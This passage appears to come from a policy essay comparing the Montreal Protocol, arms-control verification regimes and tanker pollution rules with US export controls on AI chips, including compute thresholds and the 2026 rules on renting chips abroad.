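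Real countries are not equal. If Sunstein is right, the United States gained from cutting CFCs regardless of what others did, so it needed no trade threat to persuade it. The trade ban would have mattered more to countries that expected smaller benefits. It also relied on customs officers being able to stop the goods, which works for refrigerators or AI chips but not for model weights.

### Paying poorer countries and tightening the schedule

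Trade threats alone might have looked like bullying to poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The treaty gave them a ten-year grace period, and in 1990 members added a Multilateral Fund to cover the poorer countries' compliance costs. Rich countries pay into the fund according to the United Nations scale of contributions, and by July 2007 they had paid $2.27 billion.

These concessions had drawbacks. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory study, argues that the grace period made the agreement less stable and that developing countries could have bargained for more money. In *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company, Greenpeace objected that the treaty protected chemical companies' profits by letting them keep selling obsolete products in developing countries, where CFCs remained legal until 2010. The complaint has some force, since giving companies and reluctant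 states more time in order to win them over also lets the damage continue for longer.

The 1987 text set modest first targets, requiring a 50% cut by 1998. Members could speed up the schedule for listed chemicals by agreeing to an adjustment, without a new treaty. Adding other chemicals required an amendment that each country had to ratify. In London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, members moved to a complete ban and extended it to more substances. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the agreement seven times.

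Dugoua thinks the modest start was an advantage. Even a small cut, if it is binding, gives companies a reason to develop alternatives. Their work lowers the expected cost of the next cut, and governments can then agree to a deeper one. The Montreal Protocol could therefore be more than a formality even if, as economic theory predicts, countries only sign environmental agreements that cost them little.

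Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases. Its emission limits lasted only five years. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the following period, but it could insist on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. The comparison can't isolate the effect of treaty design, because replacing fossil fuels is much harder than replacing CFCs.

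### How much depended on cheap substitutes

Industry could make much of the first 50% cut in CFCs cheaply. Manufacturers could replace aerosols with pump sprays at practically no cost, and other users could recycle CFCs or waste less. In 1988 American regulators approved an existing chemical, HCFC-22, for fast-food packaging foam.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning. Chemists had known about the likely substitutes for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity, learn to make them cheaply in bulk and redesign equipment. DuPont estimated in 1986 that this would take about five years with the right incentives, but said that neither the market nor regulation had yet provided them. When the company announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it was still not certain of success. It warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone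 Killers* that if alternatives were late, builders might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in the breeze. The common claim that substitutes were ready before the treaty is therefore only partly true.

The trade ban depended heavily on costs staying low. In the ten-country example, if cutting CFCs cost 10 instead of 4, a country would gain nothing by joining even when all nine others were members. If it cost 2, a country would gain by joining once more than five others had joined. Each tightening of the schedule also depended on low costs, and so did the fund, because rich countries might not have paid for a far more expensive transition. Governments could copy the expert panels, the minimum-participation clause and the adjustable schedule for almost any technology, but engineers can find a substitute sooner only if one exists.

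The closest parallel in AI would be a safer way to build or run models that still did most of what customers wanted, and that at least one leading company expected to sell more profitably than its rivals could.

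## How nuclear, chemical and shipping regimes built supplier control and verification

Limits on weapons are harder to check than limits on CFCs. A government can report its CFC production while revealing almost nothing of military value, but an inspector looking for one banned model in a missile factory will also see the permitted ones. Since the 1950s, governments have tried to avoid this problem by monitoring from a distance, designing inspections that reveal less, and moving the check to the company that sells or builds the equipment.

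### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating risky, but the same monitoring may show a rival where to strike. If no level of monitoring both deters cheating and keeps states secure, they will arm even though an agreement would leave all of them better off.

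Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Suppose that in any period an attempt to build a forbidden weapon costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that having the weapon is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught without it. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *d*. Detection ends the agreement, and so does success, because the cheat reveals the weapon to gain bargaining power. Either way the cheat loses its reward for complying, which can be at most *S*, the total that the two sides save by having an agreement. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the state will comply only if

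[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

For example, let *p* be 0.1, *S* 10, *G* 60 and *k* 1. The temptation on the right side is then 5 and the expected loss on the left side is 1 + 9*d*, so the chance of detection, *d*, must be at least 44%. If spies and satellites already detect violations with a 50% chance, the two states don't need inspectors. If that chance is only 20%, inspectors have to raise it to 44%. If inspections that thorough would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no agreement is possible.

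Between the world wars, France would not limit land and air forces without inspections, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to making bombers. The victors' supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that such inspections could work. Britain refused inspections. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

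In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassination. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, which American officials took as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the war of 2003.

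The superpowers had more success with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles on mobile launchers that satellites could not reliably track. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either. From 1986 they asked instead for close access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The Americans judged this access sufficient, although the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations.

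Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk, concluding that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This makes the theory harder to apply to a current negotiation, because a government's fear of inspection may be sincere, exaggerated or a cover for something else, and outsiders can seldom tell which at the time. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

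### Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could identify most underground explosions down to five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Theorists then calculated that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would give a much weaker signal.

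Seismology was a small field at the time, and instruments differed from one observatory to the next. The American government responded with Project Vela, which paid for research and for about 120 standardised stations in some 60 countries. Seismologists learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves they produce. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. As a result, an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Host countries revealed little by accepting a station, because a seismometer records ground movement and not much else.

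The new knowledge came too late for the negotiations of 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered two or three. The two countries and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They continued testing underground.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, so a prototype was already working when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations. Most are seismic, and the others detect sound in the sea and air or sample the air for radioactive particles. An international organisation in Vienna collects the data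 and shares them with all members, so a state without spy satellites does not have to trust one that has them. An on-site inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, and the inspected state may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to testing.

The test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty has never taken effect, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, when opponents still cited doubts about verification, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an on-site inspection. Scientists largely created the means of verifying a test ban, but the major powers stopped testing in the 1990s mostly because the Cold War had ended.

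Satellites made a similar difference to missile limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance for the superpowers' success in 1972 after the failed freeze of 1964, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the growing difference between Soviet missiles and space rockets. Both changes happened over the same few years, so comparing 1964 with 1972 can't show which mattered more.

### Trial inspections in the chemical industry

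Negotiators working on a chemical weapons ban in the 1980s had to worry about commercial secrets as well as military ones. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step, so inspectors would have to visit ordinary factories. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, much as it had for missiles, and met similar resistance.

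From 1988, while the chemical weapons treaty was still being negotiated, the American, British, Soviet and other governments held trial inspections on their own territory. Chemical companies opened their plants for the trials, and their engineers could point out which records and samples would prove that a plant made what its owner declared and which would reveal a valuable process. Britain and others also held trials at military sites. The trials helped negotiators develop rules for "managed access", which let a host cover equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. The host must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' suspicions by other means. Inspectors can also analyse samples with software that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty.

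Chemical companies had their own reasons to help. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, which was already strongly taboo, and they preferred rules they had helped to write. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American chemical firms lobbied for it, partly because they feared losing exports.

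The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It now has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining and failed to comply with inspections, as Wasil and colleagues recount. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Negotiators spent years making that procedure acceptable, but it has been tested only in exercises.

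### The missing inspections for germ weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the 1990s trying to add the inspections it had lacked since 1972. Government experts reviewed possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations began in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft protocol with declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed.

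Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information. American officials also argued that the protocol would do little to detect cheating. Detection is hard because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a germ laboratory can quickly destroy its stock and replace it from a tiny sample. The two objections illustrate the trade-off, because visits thorough enough to detect cheating would have put more proprietary information at risk. The strain an inspector would want to test may be a company's most valuable secret.

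The chemical industry had helped to design inspections that it could accept, whereas American drug companies opposed routine visits to their sites. More trials and earlier consultation might have helped to save the protocol. But biological weapons programmes, unlike most chemical ones, do not need large plants or tonnes of material, so better procedures could have protected more secrets without necessarily finding more violations.

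### Controlling nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged its members to require that nuclear exports be under safeguards, meaning international inspections and accounting. But France, a major supplier, had not joined the treaty, and exporters were competing to sell whole plants that could produce bomb material.

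Seven supplier states, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London the following year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1978 the group, by then larger, published common guidelines listing goods that members would export only under safeguards and only if the recipient promised not to use them for explosives. Members also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

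France dropped plans to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, though US pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines. Pakistan then turned to uranium enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. Many of these parts were not on any control list. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

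According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq came very close to acquiring a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War while hiding the extent of its programme from the United States. In 1992 the suppliers responded by adding a second list, which covered industrial goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and began requiring most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Even so, Wasil and colleagues report that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and that inspectors confirmed the violations only afterwards.

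These cases suggest that supplier controls delayed determined states and raised their costs more often than they stopped them. A delay can be valuable if it gives diplomats time or outlasts the government that wanted the weapon. Nobody knows how many countries never began a programme because the equipment was hard to get. American security guarantees and the norm against nuclear weapons also discouraged the same countries over the same years, so the group's effect is very hard to isolate.

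Supplier control avoids much of the trade-off between transparency and security. Exporters can check their own sales records without entering the buyer's military bases, although safeguards still require access to the plants that use the goods. But an exporter learns nothing about what a country makes for itself or buys from sellers outside the regime. Members can also loosen the rules when it serves their other interests. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

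### Oil tankers and the design of rules

Oil tankers carry no significant military secrets, but their crews break rules far from any witness. After delivering the oil, crews used to fill some of the cargo tanks with seawater for stability, wash out the others, and pump the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left in the tanks at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average voyage. Tankers together discharged a million tons or more a year.

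The first treaty on intentional oil pollution, agreed in 1954 and in force from 1958, prohibited ships from dumping oil within a certain distance of land. Governments extended the limits in 1962, according to the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, which has managed the treaty almost from the start. The policy failed for more than 15 years. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) identifies the turning point as a change of leadership from Britain, which had moderate concern and influence, to the United States, which cared far more about the problem and could put much more pressure on others.

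The treaty that followed, MARPOL, dates from 1973 and 1978, and its rules on oil took effect on 2 October 1983, according to OSPAR's *North Sea Manual on Maritime Pollution Offences*. The treaty regulated the same pollution both by limiting what captains could discharge and by specifying what equipment a tanker must have. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either separate tanks for ballast water or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the separate tanks, and later ones needed both.

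| Rule | How others could detect a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Near coasts, discharges must leave no visible oil | Patrols by air and sea | Courts of the state that saw it |
| Elsewhere, at most 60 litres of oil per mile | Patrols by air and sea | Courts of the state where the ship was registered |
| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | Inspection on arrival at an oil-exporting port | Courts of either state |
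| Required equipment on board | Inspection during construction or in any port | Courts of the inspecting state, which could also detain the ship |

If 0.4% of the cargo stayed in the tanks, the limit of 1/15,000 required a captain to cut the discharge sixtyfold, from 400 tons to less than 7 on an average voyage. The rule would have practically eliminated the pollution if captains had followed it. But the best evidence of a violation was a tanker that arrived with suspiciously clean tanks at a port where it was about to load, and the exporting state had less reason to inspect the tanks than the countries whose beaches the oil had reached.

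In *Regime design matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) found that tanker owners complied with the equipment rule at much higher rates than operators complied with the discharge rule. Both rules gave companies strong economic reasons to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the rules' design. An illegal discharge lasted a few hours at sea, but a tanker without the right tanks was in violation every day and in every port. An owner whose ship was detained would lose its earnings, a more certain penalty than a fine from a distant court. In a related article, Mitchell (1994) adds that the successful rules prevented most violations, so regulators did not have to catch and punish them afterwards. An owner who wanted to skip the equipment, for example, would have needed a shipyard willing to build an illegal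 ship.

Few studies of treaties offer so clear a comparison, but the two rules differed in several ways at once, so it cannot show which difference mattered most. A ship can also have the equipment without polluting less. Separate ballast tanks keep oil and ballast water apart without any effort by the crew, but a washing system only helps if the crew uses it.

The result is more surprising because oil companies supported the discharge limits and had helped to propose them, while most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. The states agreed to the equipment rules largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. So companies can obey a rule they dislike, and they may prefer a rule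 partly because it is hard to enforce. The equipment rules also suggest that a check built into AI hardware before sale might work better than a promise about how customers will use it.

### How long it took

| Regime | Starting point | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suppliers | India's test, 1974 | Published guidelines, 1978 | 4 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | First talks, 1980 | Treaty with inspections, 1987 | 7 |
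| Chemical weapons | Geneva working group, 1980 | Convention in force, 1997 | 17 |
| Tanker equipment | First oil treaty, 1954 | Equipment rules in force, 1983 | 29 |
| Nuclear tests | Geneva experts, 1958 | Treaty signed, 1996, but not in force | 38 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, and the tanker rules would seem to have taken much less time if counted from 1973. The nuclear suppliers moved quickly because there were only seven of them at first, India's nuclear test had alarmed them, and they did not need the buyers' consent. They took another 14 years to agree on a list of dual-use goods, and did so only after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme prompted them to act.

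Most of the other delays were political. Project Vela built its network of stations within a few years, and the superpowers agreed on missile inspections little more than a year after the United States narrowed its demands. But the experts on nuclear tests worked for two decades before governments were ready to sign a treaty. Because they had kept working, the need for a monitoring system did not delay the treaty further.

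Governments can also stop verification much faster than they built it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on regular inspections and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could send inspectors to check anymore.

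## Export controls on chips: how they limit who can build advanced AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of enrichment equipment. Companies need an American licence to sell the most powerful chips, or the machines that make them, to China and several dozen other countries. The United States could introduce these controls quickly because it didn't need China's agreement. The controls affect the first condition for success, that only a small number of actors can build advanced AI.

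### From the lithography machine to the trained model

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designs chips but has no factories. It sends most of its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Packaging plants then join the processor to stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), factories, packaging plants and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand.

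The United States can require a licence at each of these steps, even when the seller and the factory are both foreign. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, American law covers a chip made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making it, and nearly every advanced chip factory relies on some of these.

| Step | Main companies | What the United States controls |
|---|---|---|
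| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, American toolmakers | Sales to advanced factories in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sales to China, since December 2024 |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | Work for chip designers without approval |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD | Sales above a performance limit |
| Rented computing | Data centres outside the United States | Chips for centres that serve Chinese customers, since November 2026 |

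To limit China's access to chips, export controls have to cover both finished chips and the machines that make them, since China could otherwise buy chips or make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, said its 2023 revisions limited China's ability to do either. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 rules as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

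Chips limit the size of a model because the calculation in a training run equals

number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023, can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips over the same period. A developer with 3,200 chips would need about 900 days, by which time its rivals would have newer models, so it would probably train a smaller model instead. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so a shortage limits how many people can use a model even after it is trained.

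### How the rules measure a chip

American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels this out. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast and gets the same score. If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers, the highest score counts.

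The first limit, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of calculation speed, and had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched its restricted chips in AI calculation but had slower connections. A year later the US government dropped the condition about connections, so both chips needed export licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has a lot of fast memory. TPP does not include memory, which often matters more than calculation speed for running a finished model.

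### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without importing it, by connecting remotely to one in another country. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that chips differ from missiles in this way. On the same programme, in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese firms.

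The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to The National Law Review, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo count in the same way.

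Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 and H200 (2022–2024) | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 330 |

A developer can calculate how much training the limit allows without knowing the type of chip. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Chips running at 40% of that peak would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The limit is therefore strict for frontier training today, but because it is fixed, it loosens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, in three years a Chinese company could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by training for less than five months on chips rented without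 a license.

Companies can't avoid the limit simply by splitting a training run between buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked data centers", meaning sites that operate as a single pool of computing. It also includes chips rented through intermediaries, and an exporter must consider whether a non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese one. The wording restricts running finished models less, because a company can serve customers from many small sites that don't have to be linked.

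The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. They must obtain records of whom a data centre serves and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. A data centre that takes on large Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

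Much will depend on how officials decide licence applications. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that they will judge these case by case, that the criteria remain unclear, and that the rule does not settle what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, is exempt if the parties file a report.

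Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials see a high risk that the chips will go from there to China. These additions bring the list of countries with this requirement to about 45. Shipments to American-owned users in the five countries are exempt if the parties report them monthly. The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment, since officials will presume that most licence applications for it should be approved.

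The rule's foundry provisions address the risk that a Chinese firm might design a powerful chip and have a foreign foundry make it. Foundries must presume that certain advanced processors are data-centre chips. For designers in China and many other countries, the new rule removes or narrows some of the ways foundries could overcome that presumption. A foundry now needs a licence to supply covered chips to any designer that lacks approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for some firms in Israel, where designers cannot qualify as authorised.

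### Four years of tightening and reversal

From 2022 to early 2025, each major change made the controls stricter. The October 2022 rule covered chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, as summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to more countries, notably Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the 2024 revision added memory chips.

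In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips freely, most other countries could buy them under conditions, and adversaries could not buy them. The rule also controlled exports of unpublished model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It came closer than any other American rule to limiting the number of frontier developers everywhere, not only in China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026, along with the control on weights.

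Policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. The H200's score of 15,800 is more than three times the original limit of 4,800. A January 2026 rule let officials consider H200 licence applications case by case.

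Chinese buyers were able to comment on the safeguards meant to restrain them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for edits, and the lawyer presented the Chinese companies' position to officials. It is not clear whether the department adopted any of the changes.

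*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. In August, Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted purchases, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A blacklisted Chinese university bought some Nvidia H200 chips in October, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Straits Times. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

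The approvals fit poorly with the November rule, though the same department issued both within a year. If all 880,000 chips had been H200s, they would have supplied more than 1,100 times the computing that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. For several months, the main barrier to the sales was a decision in Beijing, which China could reverse at any time.

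American controls can change quickly because the law leaves most of the decision to the executive branch. A president can impose a rule in three days and drop it just as fast. A president can also offer to relax it in trade talks, which makes it hard for allies, companies or the Chinese government to count on the controls lasting.

### The attempt to write the controls into law

Members of both parties in Congress want to reduce that discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill with two performance thresholds. Chips above the first would need a licence, and the government could not license chips above the second for countries of concern (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution.

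This last power may be weaker than it sounds. A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades but has never used it to block a sale. The fixed upper threshold would constrain a president more, because changing it would take a new law.

The bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is one of three chip measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, while the Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The White House has given technical advice on the measures without endorsing them. A revised OVERWATCH text would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

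Support for chip restrictions grew in November, after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that investigators suspect of smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both favoured including the restrictions in the final bill, but Congress had still not passed it in early December. The head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His guess is an informed one, but his group campaigns on the issue. A year earlier, Congress had dropped a popular provision, opposed by Nvidia, that would have given American buyers priority for chips.

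A statute would make the controls more reliable but also harder to correct. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and the president could not remove them until a defence law signed in 2013 allowed it. By then American manufacturers had complained for years that the rules were driving away customers.

### How much compute China has

The best public counts of AI hardware are incomplete. In 2025, researchers connected with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's true share could be noticeably different. It also counted machines by location, so China's share excludes machines that Chinese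 companies rent abroad.

China gets compute from several sources besides new American chips, including older stock, rented machines, domestic production and smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate in December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Legal sales are now very small, and Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

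The effect of the controls is harder to estimate than the stock, because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Huang has called China a $50 billion AI market that is "effectively closed" to American industry. That figure suggests the lost purchases are large, though he had a reason to emphasise them, and domestic chips have replaced some. Beijing's own restrictions have also kept sales down since early 2026, so the American rules are not the only cause of this year's low sales.

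Chinese developers have given some direct evidence that the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a few months later DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model with 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The cluster's total score was about 32 million TPP, less than three times what a Chinese company may now rent at one site without a licence. V3 came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. The controls probably made DeepSeek's work slower and harder, but they did not stop it from building advanced AI.

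### Selling or denying chips

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the one ingredient of AI that the United States can withhold, and that the American lead depends on withholding it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry whatever the United States did, but that this would take many years and sales would only help Chinese developers in the meantime. Senators have made the case in military terms, for example in the opening statements in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Chips are also in short supply, so selling one to China may mean that an American company cannot buy it.

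Huang accepts some limits for national security but opposes a ban on all sales. He argues that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep relying on American technology. A ban, in his view, would give Huawei a large home market without its strongest competitor, and Huawei could use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite rules makes a related argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He says the rules led foreign manufacturers to develop and advertise satellites without American parts. He also says, without giving a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

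Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia would earn billions from Chinese sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips.

When the United States offered China the H200, a strong chip, Beijing limited purchases of it, which counts against the claim that sales create dependence. Defenders of sales can answer that three years of American controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on foreign chips, and that an earlier, steadier offer might have worked. That may be true, but China now has little reason to trust a new promise of steady supply from a government that has changed its policy several times. Dependence also gives the United States influence only if it might cut off the supply, and that threat gives China a reason to build its own chips.

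The satellite comparison only partly supports Huang's argument. European companies could already build satellites in 1998, so customers could buy from them instead. Chinese chipmakers have no equivalent to ASML's most advanced machines, and replacing those machines is much harder than removing American parts from a satellite. Denying China chips therefore has fewer drawbacks while the controls on machinery hold. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that those controls were crucial to the American lead. The United States could in principle sell China chips but not the machines, which would fit Huang's aim of keeping China dependent better than selling both.

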